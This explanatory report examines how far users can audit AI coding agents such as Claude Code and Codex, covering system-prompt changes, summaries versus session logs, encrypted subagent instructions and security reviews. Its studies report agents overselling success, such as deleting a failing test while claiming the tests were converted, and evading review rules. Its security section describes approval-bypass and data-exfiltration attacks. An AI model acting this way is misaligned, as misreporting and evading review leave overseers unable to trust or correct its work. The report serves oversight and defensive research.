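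The notes did not help identify the other two causes. The entries for 26 March describe a new prompt that encourages people returning to an idle session to clear it, but do not mention discarded thinking. Those for 10 April list a fix for resumed sessions that lost context. That fault resembled the caching bug but was separate from it, and lay in how the client loaded saved conversations.

Users could have seen the effort value and the 25-word limit by intercepting a request in any ordinary session. They didn't have to capture the prompt themselves, because Piebald (2026), a company that makes a tool for AI-assisted development, publishes Claude Code's prompts and updates the list within minutes of each release. On 16 April, the day it introduced the limit, Anthropic also added a setting that records complete requests and responses for debugging.

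The caching bug would have been much harder to catch this way. Paixão and colleagues recorded only the first request of each session, but the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. An investigator would have had to resume such a session and notice that every later request contained the instruction to discard thinking. The server discarded the thinking, so the conversation on the user's disk could look complete even though the model no longer had all of it. Token counts in the log offered a clue, because they would show repeated cache misses.

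Even with the source, outsiders might still have missed the bug. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source of a version released after the bug was introduced and before it was fixed, so the exposed files probably contained it. Anthropic's own reviewers had the source and missed the bug. When the company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code change, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 needed other code repositories for context, and an outsider with only the client would not have had all of them.

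Only Anthropic could use the server data. In a later comment, Cherny said he had read five transcripts from a user who was still getting made-up answers. The company's telemetry showed that the user's client had requested high effort every time, which ruled out the default setting as the cause. But the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and part of a commit identifier. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user in the discussion then reported a huge improvement, but the user whose transcripts he had read soon got similarly poor results again.

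### Measuring the effect of one prompt line

A reader who saw the 25-word limit in a captured prompt could not have known from the text alone that it made the code worse. The line looks harmless, and they might have welcomed it as a way to save tokens. Anthropic's engineers measured its effect by ablation, removing individual lines from the system prompt and rerunning the evaluations. On one evaluation, the limit accounted for a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

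Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or repeated runs, or say whether the 3% drop was in percentage points. Anyone who looks at enough evaluations will eventually find one that drops by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same result, and removing the line had little downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for better evidence. But the 3% figure is a weak basis for estimating how much quality dropped for users.

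An effect this small is hard to detect. If an agent solves about half of its tasks and each version of the prompt gets *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(0.5/*n*). For a gap of three percentage points to be twice that error, *n* must be about 2,200. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number, but it is still far more than a developer could judge from work done in the four days the limit was in place.

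Ablation also measures a line's effect only in the presence of all the others, and more runs cannot change that. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing, even though together they do harm. Anthropic says the 25-word limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same instruction might do no damage in a different prompt.

Outsiders with a fixed set of tasks and enough money for repeated runs can do this kind of test, because Claude Code lets users supply their own system prompt. InfoQ describes a less careful attempt by a Reddit user who found that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the limit. The user wrote a hook to counteract five bad habits at once and reported better results. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the hook also included an instruction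 to reread sources, which alone could explain the improvement.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It also promised to send instructions meant for one model only to that model, to test changes that might make the agent less capable for longer and release them gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. It had already built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It did not promise to announce each prompt change, which a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for.

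Outsiders can use captured requests to check whether different models get different prompts, but not which tests Anthropic ran before a release. For the tests, they have to rely on what Anthropic's employees have said. In July, Willison (2026) published *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. They said that a designated engineer must approve any change to the system prompt and that each model now has its own version. When Willison asked whether they could be completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the results, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence," and added that the team was building more tests from user complaints.

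The same month, Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt for its newest models, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic's tests had also found no decline from the 25-word limit in the weeks before its release. The new result is stronger evidence if Anthropic has since broadened its tests, as it promised, but the article does not describe them.

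By November, the release notes covered some changes of the kind that Anthropic had not announced in spring. Anthropic (2026) listed new wording for what the model is told when a safeguard stops a subagent, and revised design guidance on typefaces. The notes don't show whether Anthropic announces every such edit. In the entry for 4 November, Anthropic warns that Claude Code may drop the model's earlier thinking when someone resumes a conversation begun in version 2.1.286 or earlier. Unlike in March, a user whose agent became forgetful after that update could have found a likely cause in the notes.

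## How much of an agent's activity its display and summaries show

Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code was possible because the client had stored its tool calls in session logs. Most users rarely open these logs. They watch the terminal while the agent works, or read its closing message later.

The live display, the summary and the session log are three different records of the same work. In the example of the failing sales-tax test, the display might print one line per command, and the summary might read "Fixed the tax calculation, all tests pass." The session log would contain every command with its output. The client produces the display and the log from the tool calls, but the model writes the summary, so the summary can describe a test run that never took place.

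### File names replaced by counts

Claude Code used to print a line for each file the model read. An example from Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for coding agents, lists `package.json`, `tsconfig.json` and `README.md` with the number of lines read from each. An update in early 2026 replaced this list with a count, "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)".

By February, The Register had reported on developers' objections. According to *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, Briefly's digest of that article, they objected because they used the file names to check security, confirm that the agent had the right context, review conversations afterwards, and stop misdirected runs before they wasted tokens.

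Boris Cherny wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic shortened the display because Opus 4.6's output could overwhelm a terminal. He said the first models in Claude Code could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, while Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for over a month before the release. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but gave no figures.

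One commenter, a chief technology officer, explained why a count was not enough. In a large codebase, files with "payment" in their names can belong to unrelated parts of the business, so this user wanted to see in the first three seconds where the agent was looking, and then turn to other work. The problem was more serious for a screen-reader user. Sighted users could skim the detailed view, but this user had to listen to subagent transcripts, thinking and file contents line by line, and so had to choose between no information and all of it.

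Anthropic kept the count as the default and changed verbose mode to show file paths without the thinking and other output, which users could now see by pressing Ctrl+O. Users could see file names again, but only if they found the setting. Many had asked for a separate switch, and some did not expect "verbose" to mean a modest amount of detail. Cherny's argument is reasonable for a session that reads hundreds of files but weak for three files, whose names take up little more room than the count.

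The session log continued to record the file names, so Laurenzo's analysis could still count file reads in March. The change did not depend on Claude Code being closed, since any client, open or closed, can print either the count or every path. But if the client had been open, the objectors could have changed the display themselves instead of persuading Anthropic to do it.

Later releases hid more in some views. Anthropic's notes for 10 April describe a focus mode in which the user sees only the model's final message. In August, users following a session through Remote Control could see the tool calls of a foreground subagent, but Anthropic noted that they could still see only the status of background subagents, which are the default. Until 17 April, a bug sometimes kept Claude Code's transcript view from showing the full text of a multi-line command that began with a comment. Anthropic classed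 this bug as a way to mislead the user.

### What summaries leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared summaries with logs across 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The sessions, 83% of which used Claude Code, come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents.

The researchers took the last message of each session as its summary and had a language model split it into separate claims. To find the tool call each claim referred to, a program first matched file names and commands, and a model handled the claims the program could not match. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the session's tool calls.

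The summaries' brevity explains much of this result. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median summary had four claims. Because the method matched each claim to at most one call, four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 calls, even if one claim, such as "updated all 20 test files", described many calls. A list of every file read would also be too detailed to serve as a summary.

To estimate what a reader could recover, the researchers gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the types of action behind it, such as reading, writing or running commands. They did not test human readers. They scored the list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing entries. The average score was 0.20, which the paper describes as about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score, since a fully correct list of four actions would score only 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or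 0.13, against a log of 59.

A sparse summary was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where this happened, summaries left out just 1.6 percentage points more of the tool calls than in other sessions.

The paper also reports that summaries drifted towards the agent's original plan as the work departed from it. Part of this pattern follows from the formulas, because a summary cannot match the plan better than it matches the log if the log contains every planned step in the planned order. Still, agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average, so a summary that agrees with the plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out.

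None of these measures shows whether the missing information mattered. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They recorded agents working on 37 real software problems and wrote 4,799 questions about the failures, progress, risks and decisions in that work. One model then answered the same questions from different records.

| Record | Average length in characters | Score on the questions |
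|---|---|---|
| Structured summary alone | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| All the agent's reports to the user | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record, including the model's reasoning | Not given | 92.7% |

The researchers wrote the questions from the full record, which gave it an advantage. But the gap was about as large, 36 points, for a sample of questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervising the work. In one session, the agent found that its repair to Django, a web framework, could cause a server error for some sites when a user changed their password and then returned on another device. Its progress reports did not explain this risk, so a reviewer who relied on them would have had no reason to ask about it.

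Better writing would help only a little. Rewriting the reports from the full record at the same length raised scores by about eight points. Many of the unanswered questions concerned events that the reports mentioned in too little detail. In 99 such cases, adding another mention brought no detectable improvement, while adding evidence selected using the correct answers did about 19 points better.

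### Whether the claims are true

A summary can omit most of a session and still be accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure accuracy, by having a model judge whether the log supported each claim. The model found no support for 35.3% of the claims. The researchers then judged 99 of the claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found support for 36% of this sample, compared with the model's 67%. The agreement score was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

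The check had failed, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the 35.3%. They could not use the hand-coded figure instead, because the 99 claims came only from those the matching program could not place, and were not a simple random sample even of those. An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. One summary included the claim "All tests pass", which might have been true even though the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

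Two months later, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human judgement to study this question in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One author compared 435 summaries from SWE-chat with the preceding records, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 summaries (37%). They counted claims as unfaithful if they went beyond the evidence or contradicted it, so the share of summaries with a plainly false statement is presumably lower.

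Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the success of the work, often alongside real progress. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for more serious cases. Zhang's team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's work. It defined two behaviours:

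- Overselling success means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports.
- Monitor evasion means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against written criteria. It marked a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into production. While developing the criteria, the team used a second model to argue against the severe verdicts and reviewed the disagreements by hand.

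The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%, compared with 0.1% and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. The widely quoted figure of about 2% therefore describes only the SWE-chat sessions, and each rate was about 1% across the whole sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose sessions contained explicit review rules and so gave the agent more rules to break.

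In one case of overselling, a user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent removed a failing test. It acknowledged the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and listed 16 converted tests in the same file. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the work was complete.

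Yang and colleagues' 37% and Transluce's 1.8% both come from SWE-chat, but they are compatible because the first includes any unfaithful claim, however minor, and the second includes only severe cases. Transluce's judge may also have missed some cases, since Zhang's team found omissions harder to detect than false statements.

Open-source clients do not appear to report an agent's activity more fully than proprietary ones. On 12 problems that Xu and colleagues ran in several clients, the gap between the reports and the full record was 41 points in Claude Code and 39 in Pi, an open-source agent. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared final messages with command logs in controlled runs and counted the runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then wrote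 almost nothing. The open-source Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations never did. The samples are too small to rank the products, and the models differed as well as the clients.

### What the log adds and what it costs to read

Before accepting a change, a developer can read the diff, which lists the added and deleted lines. A developer who looked for the deleted integration test would find it there. The diff doesn't show whether the agent ran the remaining tests, but a session log can. In the sales-tax example, the user could find the last test command in the log, check that it came after the last edit, and read its output.

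*AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of logs from agents that run on GitHub's servers. Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, the token use of each step, and every tool call with its arguments and result. A user can see from the log what the agent tried before it settled on a fix, and which commands it ran that left no trace in the diff.

Reading everything takes a lot of time. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the terminal text raised the score by 22 points but was about four times as long as the agent's reports. At 25,477 characters, or roughly 4,000 words, it would take more than a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. More material also does not guarantee better judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found plain lists of actions cumbersome to check and an interface designed for finding errors improved their confidence more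 than their accuracy.

Users also lose time when they miss a false claim. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a challenged claim took a further 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time on average (median 5.6 minutes). For a small change, reading every log in full would probably take a user more time than it saved. But these figures cover only problems that users noticed, and an error that reaches production can do far more harm.

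Checking the claims a decision depends on is usually enough. The log should show a test run for "all tests pass" and a push to the right place for "pushed". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that clients automate part of this by marking claimed outcomes that no action in the log verifies.

A model can also help check summaries against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that does this using the types of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Questioning the agent directly takes even less effort, and Xu and colleagues found that agents correctly answered 93.6% of the questions about their own work. But the user has to know what to ask, which is difficult when the summary gives no hint of a problem.

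These checks depend on the log being complete and readable. In April, Anthropic fixed a fault that could stop Claude Code from writing to the log, for example when the disk was full, without any record of the failure. In July, it added a rule against tampering with session logs in auto mode, where the agent asks for approval less often. In August, it fixed another fault that could silently overwrite one session's log with another's. Even a complete log can contain entries that its owner cannot read, as Codex users found with encrypted instructions.

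## Encrypted instructions in Codex, an open client

Anyone can read the source of the Codex client, including the code that writes its session logs. But since the summer of 2026, some of those logs have contained instructions to subagents that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The model's reasoning and compacted versions of long conversations were already encrypted when they reached the client.

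### What the public source shows

Codex's repository contains the instructions for each OpenAI model, the templates for the client's other messages and the code that combines them into a request. Each message in a request has a role, which determines how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles in descending order of weight as system, developer, user and assistant. Readers of the source cannot see the system message, which ranks highest.

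Readers can also check how the client restricts commands. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the client enforces the user's limits on file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. Users can put an MCP server under such limits too, with the command `codex sandbox`.

One line in the instructions for GPT-5.5 attracted wide attention in April 2026. It told the model, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or any other creature unless clearly relevant to the user's question. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April. Wired reported on it the same day, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. Slashdot noted that the instructions for earlier models in the same file did not include it. Readers could therefore guess that OpenAI was suppressing a habit of its newest model, but they could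 not tell where the habit came from.

OpenAI explained the line the next day in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT users had been able to select a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward OpenAI used to train it had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many goblins in the model-written text it had reused for training. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added the line to Codex as a stopgap.

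The same article includes a command that starts Codex without the line. It copies the instructions from a file on the user's machine, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and passes the rest to the client. Users of a closed client can find such a line by intercepting a request, so the open source code mainly made the line easier to find and to compare between models. The explanation came from OpenAI's training records, which are not public.

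### Reasoning

Codex sent the whole conversation with every request when Bolin described its design in January 2026, even though OpenAI's API lets a client refer to an earlier response stored on the server. Complete requests are simpler for the server to handle. They also suit customers with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data.

The model benefits from having its earlier reasoning when it continues a task. This design makes that difficult because OpenAI keeps the full text from users and, under zero data retention, cannot store it. OpenAI's server therefore encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the client, which keeps it and sends it back with later requests.

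In the example of the failing sales-tax test, the first response might contain a reasoning item and a tool call to run the tests. The reasoning item consists of a short readable summary and a long encrypted string. Codex runs the tests, adds their output and sends everything back to the server, which decrypts the string for the model. According to Bolin, OpenAI keeps the decryption key for a customer with zero data retention, but not the customer's data.

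In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's encrypted reasoning blocks. Both companies appear to use authenticated encryption, which lets the server detect any change to the encrypted text. When Green altered a block and sent it back, the server returned an error. More thinking produced longer blocks. OpenAI's blocks seem to follow Fernet, a published format for encrypted data, though Green calls this partly a guess. Anthropic's format is more complicated, and the part it calls a "signature" does not appear to contain a cryptographic signature. The length of that part served as evidence in the spring dispute over hidden thinking in Claude Code.

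Anthropic, too, withholds Claude's full reasoning. When users of its recent models see thinking text at all, it is normally a summary. In normal use, an auditor can read this summary but cannot compare it with the original. In August, Green added a note that a group of European researchers had since shown that the protection of such blocks is imperfect.

The encrypted items can also tie a conversation to the account that began it. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a February fault that affected customers of LiteLLM, which makes software that distributes requests among AI services. These customers spread their OpenAI requests over several API keys, for example for different Azure regions. Follow-up requests failed if they contained encrypted items and went out under a different key, which would not have happened with a plain-text conversation.

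### Compaction

In early versions of Codex, users started compaction themselves with the command `/compact`. The client sent the conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it, then put the summary at the start of the next request. The summary was ordinary text, so users could check it for missing details.

OpenAI later built a separate server function for compaction, which Codex calls automatically. The server returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, to replace the conversation. Bolin describes the encrypted item as preserving the model's latent understanding of the conversation, which leaves open whether it contains any ordinary text.

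Suppose a user tells the agent at the start of a long session not to change any tests, and hours later it changes one. With the old kind of summary, the user could see whether the rule had survived compaction. Now the user can find the rule in their first message but cannot tell whether the model still had it when it changed the test. Repeating important rules during a long session reduces the risk, but does not help the user explain an error that has already happened.

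### Instructions to subagents

In May 2026, Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them, for example to review a change for security, bugs and unreliable tests at the same time. Users could open a subagent's conversation with the `/agent` command, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

Shi traced this process through the public source and found that, for each new subagent, the main model supplies a message with the task, a name for it and, optionally, a choice of model. The main model also decides whether the subagent receives all of the earlier conversation, the last few turns or none. The client copies the working directory, sandbox and approval policy from the main agent. A reader of the source can therefore work out what a subagent is permitted to do without knowing its task.

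OpenAI changed the handling of the task message on 5 June 2026 with a pull request titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". An example in *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) shows the effect. Before the change, the log would contain a message such as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Afterwards it contains only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the message. An instruction now takes the following path:

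1. The main model, on OpenAI's servers, writes the instruction as part of a tool call.
2. OpenAI's API encrypts the instruction before it sends the call to the client.
3. The client stores the ciphertext in the session log and leaves the field for readable text empty.
4. The client starts the subagent with a new request that contains the same ciphertext.
5. OpenAI's server decrypts the instruction and gives it to the subagent's model.

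The client never has the key, so nobody can restore the readable text by editing its source code. The encryption covers new tasks, messages to a running subagent and follow-up tasks. The subagent's commands, their output, its code changes and its final result stayed readable in the log.

The change reached users in two steps. Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, dates the first release with the encryption, version 0.138.0, to 8 June. At that point it applied only to sessions using MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two subagent systems. Version 0.144.4, released on 14 July, included a model catalogue that made MultiAgentV2 compulsory for two models. Vaughan (2026) explains in another post that the setting to switch it off had no effect on those models.

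| Model | Subagent instructions in Codex, mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Readable |
| GPT-5.5 | Encrypted for a time, then apparently readable again |

The entry for GPT-5.5 follows The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Two days later, Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) still listed the model as encrypted, but it relied on an older bug report, so The Decoder is more likely to be right.

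Because the choice depended on the catalogue, someone reviewing the code in June would have found both a readable and an encrypted path, without knowing which one a user would get in July. Still, the open repository let outsiders establish when the change was made, which messages it covered and that the client had no key. With Claude Code's hidden marker, they had to work out such details from a compressed program.

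### A subagent edits the wrong module

Suppose the shop in the sales-tax example has two modules that calculate tax, one for invoices and one for monthly reports. The user asks Codex to fix the rounding on invoices and to use subagents. A subagent edits the reports module, and the invoices stay wrong.

With a readable instruction, the user could find the source of the error in a minute. If the main agent had named the reports module, the fault lay in the delegation, and the user could describe the project more clearly next time. If it had named the invoice module, the subagent had made the mistake, and a stronger model might help. An instruction that just said "fix the tax rounding" would point to a vague request somewhere along the way. With the encrypted version, the user has this much to work with:

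| Part of the session | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| User's request | Readable text |
| Main agent's reasoning | A summary at most |
| Instruction to the subagent | Ciphertext |
| Subagent's commands and edits | Readable text |
| Subagent's result | Readable text |

The readable parts give some evidence of what the instruction said. If the subagent opened the reports module without searching for it, the instruction probably named that file. If it searched for "tax" and found both modules, the instruction was probably vague. But the main agent may also have passed on part of the conversation, and the subagent could have got the wrong name from that.

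The user could ask the main agent what it wrote. Xu and colleagues found that agents often answer questions about their own work correctly, but here the user has no record to check the answer against. Running the task again may not settle the matter, because the main agent can word the instruction differently. A better test is to write a correct instruction by hand and give it to several new sessions. If they all edit the invoice module, faulty delegation becomes the more likely cause, though the original instruction remains unknown.

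The loss also affects checks that run while the agent is working. If a company used a program to examine each instruction before a subagent acts on it, that program would now receive only ciphertext. The approval step and the sandbox still apply to the subagent's commands and can stop it from deleting files outside the project. But they would allow an edit to the wrong module, because that is a normal action in a permitted folder.

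The Decoder reported that several developers had seen the handover of instructions to a subagent fail because OpenAI's servers could not decrypt the content, in some cases even when both agents used the same model.

### Why providers encrypt

According to OpenAI's API reference, encrypted reasoning is a way to continue a conversation when the server stores nothing, for example under zero data retention. OpenAI did not explain in the pull request why it encrypts subagent instructions, and it had given no reason when The Decoder reported on the change in July.

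The Decoder considered two explanations equally plausible. OpenAI may have wanted to keep competitors from training their models on the instructions, or it may have extended its usual method of passing state through the client without storing plain text on its servers. The second explanation is weaker than it looks, because before June the client already carried the instructions as readable text without OpenAI having to store anything. The need to carry state explains why the instructions pass through the client, but not why the user must be unable to read them. Reasoning, too, needs encryption only because the provider wants to keep the text secret.

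That makes protection against copying the more likely motive, though this is an inference. Well-chosen instructions could help a competitor teach its own model to divide up work, and providers were worried about distillation at the time. The Decoder mentions suspicions that Zhipu AI had trained its open model GLM-5.2 on outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The protection is incomplete, since a competitor can still collect the user's request and everything the subagents do.

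*Codex Is Still Open Source* lists other guesses, including that encryption is meant to protect messages from alteration or to bring the client into line with OpenAI's cloud service for subagents. A digital signature on readable text would prevent alteration just as well. The second guess is more plausible, because the cloud service and Codex use the same names for their main actions, but a shared format would not by itself require OpenAI to hide the text from the user.

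The same article argues that subagent instructions differ from reasoning because they direct another agent to act. Reasoning stays within one model, and users can judge it by the action that follows. An instruction is more like a work order, which the person responsible in a human organisation would expect to be able to read. Codex starts each subagent as a separate session, and users have to trace errors between sessions. This weakens a reply that a provider could make, that the main agent and its subagents often run the same model and so the instruction is one more intermediate step in a single process.

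### Attempts to get a readable copy

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, reported the loss on 13 June in issue 28058 on Codex's GitHub page, *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026). He proposed that Codex keep the encrypted message for delivery and store a readable copy of the task beside it. A fork of Codex showed that this could work, as its log contained readable text while the subagent still received only the ciphertext.

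The fork cannot decrypt anything, so the main model presumably has to write the task twice, once for the subagent and once for the log. The client could not check that the two texts match. The logged copy would usually be good enough for debugging, but it would be weaker evidence than the old log, which recorded the instruction the client actually sent. If OpenAI's server instead copied the instruction before encrypting it, users would only have to trust the server to copy it faithfully.

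Recording the traffic between Codex and OpenAI does not recover the instruction, because OpenAI encrypts it before the response leaves its servers. *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends a gateway that captures requests and responses "before encryption", but a gateway on the customer's side cannot do this. A script that runs on the user's machine before each tool call has the same limitation.

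Users have other options, each with a drawback. In July, they could choose Luna, which kept the instructions readable but was the least capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. They could tell Codex not to use subagents, but would lose the time saved by parallel work. They could also write the instructions themselves and start a separate Codex session for each, so that they had a readable copy of the instructions for every task. A user who connects Codex to another compatible server and model can avoid OpenAI's encryption.

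Companies can export other records from Codex. OpenAI says the client can send users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a logging system the customer chooses, and that Enterprise and Edu customers can also get activity logs from its Compliance Platform. According to Vaughan, OpenAI had still not disclosed in July whether those logs include readable subagent instructions. The answer matters to companies that must keep logs by law.

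### Codex and OpenAI's newer services in late 2026

There is no public sign that OpenAI has added a readable copy to Codex. Vaughan (2026) noted that OpenAI had not replied to Remizov's issue by 27 July, and version 0.145.0 did not include the fork's changes. Codex had reached version 0.172.0 by 24 November. *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (oaoage, 2026) lists the main changes, which affect links to saved conversations, command completion and the way MCP servers start, but not subagent messages. The list is short and may omit smaller changes.

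OpenAI's documentation for its cloud service suggests that the company still normally encrypts instructions to subagents. In November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models as able to run subagents through the API. The documentation's sample output shows each subagent's name in plain text and its instruction as an encrypted string. The documentation covers the API, not the Codex client, so it is only indirect evidence of how Codex treats these models.

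The API hides more than Codex did in July. It also encrypts messages from subagents back to the main agent, and developers cannot request summaries of the models' reasoning while subagents are in use. Developers can still receive the text that subagents write as they work and any calls to the developers' own tools. OpenAI also publishes the general instructions it adds for the main agent and its subagents, which explain how to create subagents and exchange messages. Developers cannot edit or remove these instructions.

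OpenAI's newer Agents API has been in public beta since 10 September. OpenAI describes it as a "managed Codex harness" in which OpenAI handles sessions and compaction, so more of the harness runs on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's API reference, the service's data format allows both plain and encrypted text between agents. OpenAI could therefore send readable instructions without designing a new format.

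## Security reviews of open and closed agents

Users can't read the encrypted instructions that Codex's subagents receive, but security reviews mostly concern the client, which reviewers can examine even if its maker doesn't publish the source code. In 2025 and 2026, reviewers found serious flaws in both open and closed clients.

### What a reviewer examines

Suppose a company wants to know whether its developers can safely open a stranger's repository with a coding agent. A reviewer would need to answer five questions, in this order:

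1. Which tools can the model call?
2. What does the approval step check before a call runs?
3. Which files in the project can change the agent's behaviour?
4. How can data leave the machine?
5. Which rules exist only in the prompt, with no code to enforce them?

A security review starts with the tools because they limit what a hijacked agent can do. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) counted 43 tools in Claude Code. A single captured request may not list all of an agent's tools. Claude Code holds back some tool definitions until the model searches for them, and Codex and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can do the same. OpenCode gives GPT models different editing tools from other models. A reviewer therefore needs either the code that registers the tools or captured requests from several sessions and models.

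Approval rules are easy to get wrong. Claude Code used to run certain read-only commands without asking, unless their arguments matched a pattern its developers considered dangerous. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) described how to get past these patterns. For three commands, the developers had overlooked a dangerous option. In another case, they had blocked an option's full name but not the shortened names that Git also accepts. Other patterns failed because Claude Code and the program it started interpreted the same command differently.

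Anthropic fixed these flaws in version 1.0.93 by listing what was permitted instead of what was forbidden. This is safer because an option missing from the list now leads to a request for approval. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) confirms the bypass and adds that an attacker first had to get untrusted text into the conversation. A stranger's repository is an easy way to do that.

Project files can also be dangerous without any involvement of the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, examined Claude Code's project settings, which are stored in the repository, so anyone who can commit to it can change them. They found three flaws:

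- The settings could define hooks that ran at startup. The user first had to accept a general trust dialog, but it didn't mention the hooks.
- The settings could approve MCP servers in advance, and the commands that started those servers then ran before the user had answered the dialog.
- The settings could redirect the client to another server, which received the user's API key, again before the user had answered. The key could also give access to files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic.

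Documentation, test projects and request interception were enough to find all three. Anthropic fixed them 36, 19 and 61 days after the reports. It made the warning in the dialog more explicit, and the client now waits for the user's answer before it starts MCP servers or sends any requests.

Data can leave a machine without an obvious upload. When a computer looks up an internet address, the name it requests reaches whoever runs that domain, so the name can carry a secret. Embrace The Red found that Claude Code ran several lookup commands without approval, which GitLab (2025) attributes to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The same researcher's post on Cline describes a leak through the chat window, which loaded images from any domain, so an image's address could contain the contents of a private file. Requiring approval for file reads would limit what an attacker could collect,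 but would not protect a secret that was already in the conversation.

A client that runs a local server also needs to check incoming requests. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a 2026 flaw in Cline that could let a malicious website send commands to such a server.

Rules that exist only in the prompt are the weakest protection. Claude refused when Embrace The Red asked it directly to leak a secret, but complied when the wording obscured the purpose. A reviewer with the source can look for code that enforces each prohibition in the prompt. A reviewer of a closed client could instead connect the client to a local server that returns a forbidden tool call and see whether the client carries it out.

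### Approval and sandboxing in eleven agents

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them in releases from July 2026. For Claude Code they had to rely on the source that Anthropic exposed in March. Users were running version 2.1.206 by July, so the entry for Claude Code below may not match the current product. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents.

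| Agent | Approval of actions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (March) | Fixed rules, then a model's assessment, then the user | Optional, with network limits |
| Codex | Rules, hooks and a reviewing model | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Four modes, from read-only to approving everything | Available on all three systems |
| OpenHands | The model's own risk rating plus fixed checks | Containers or remote machines |
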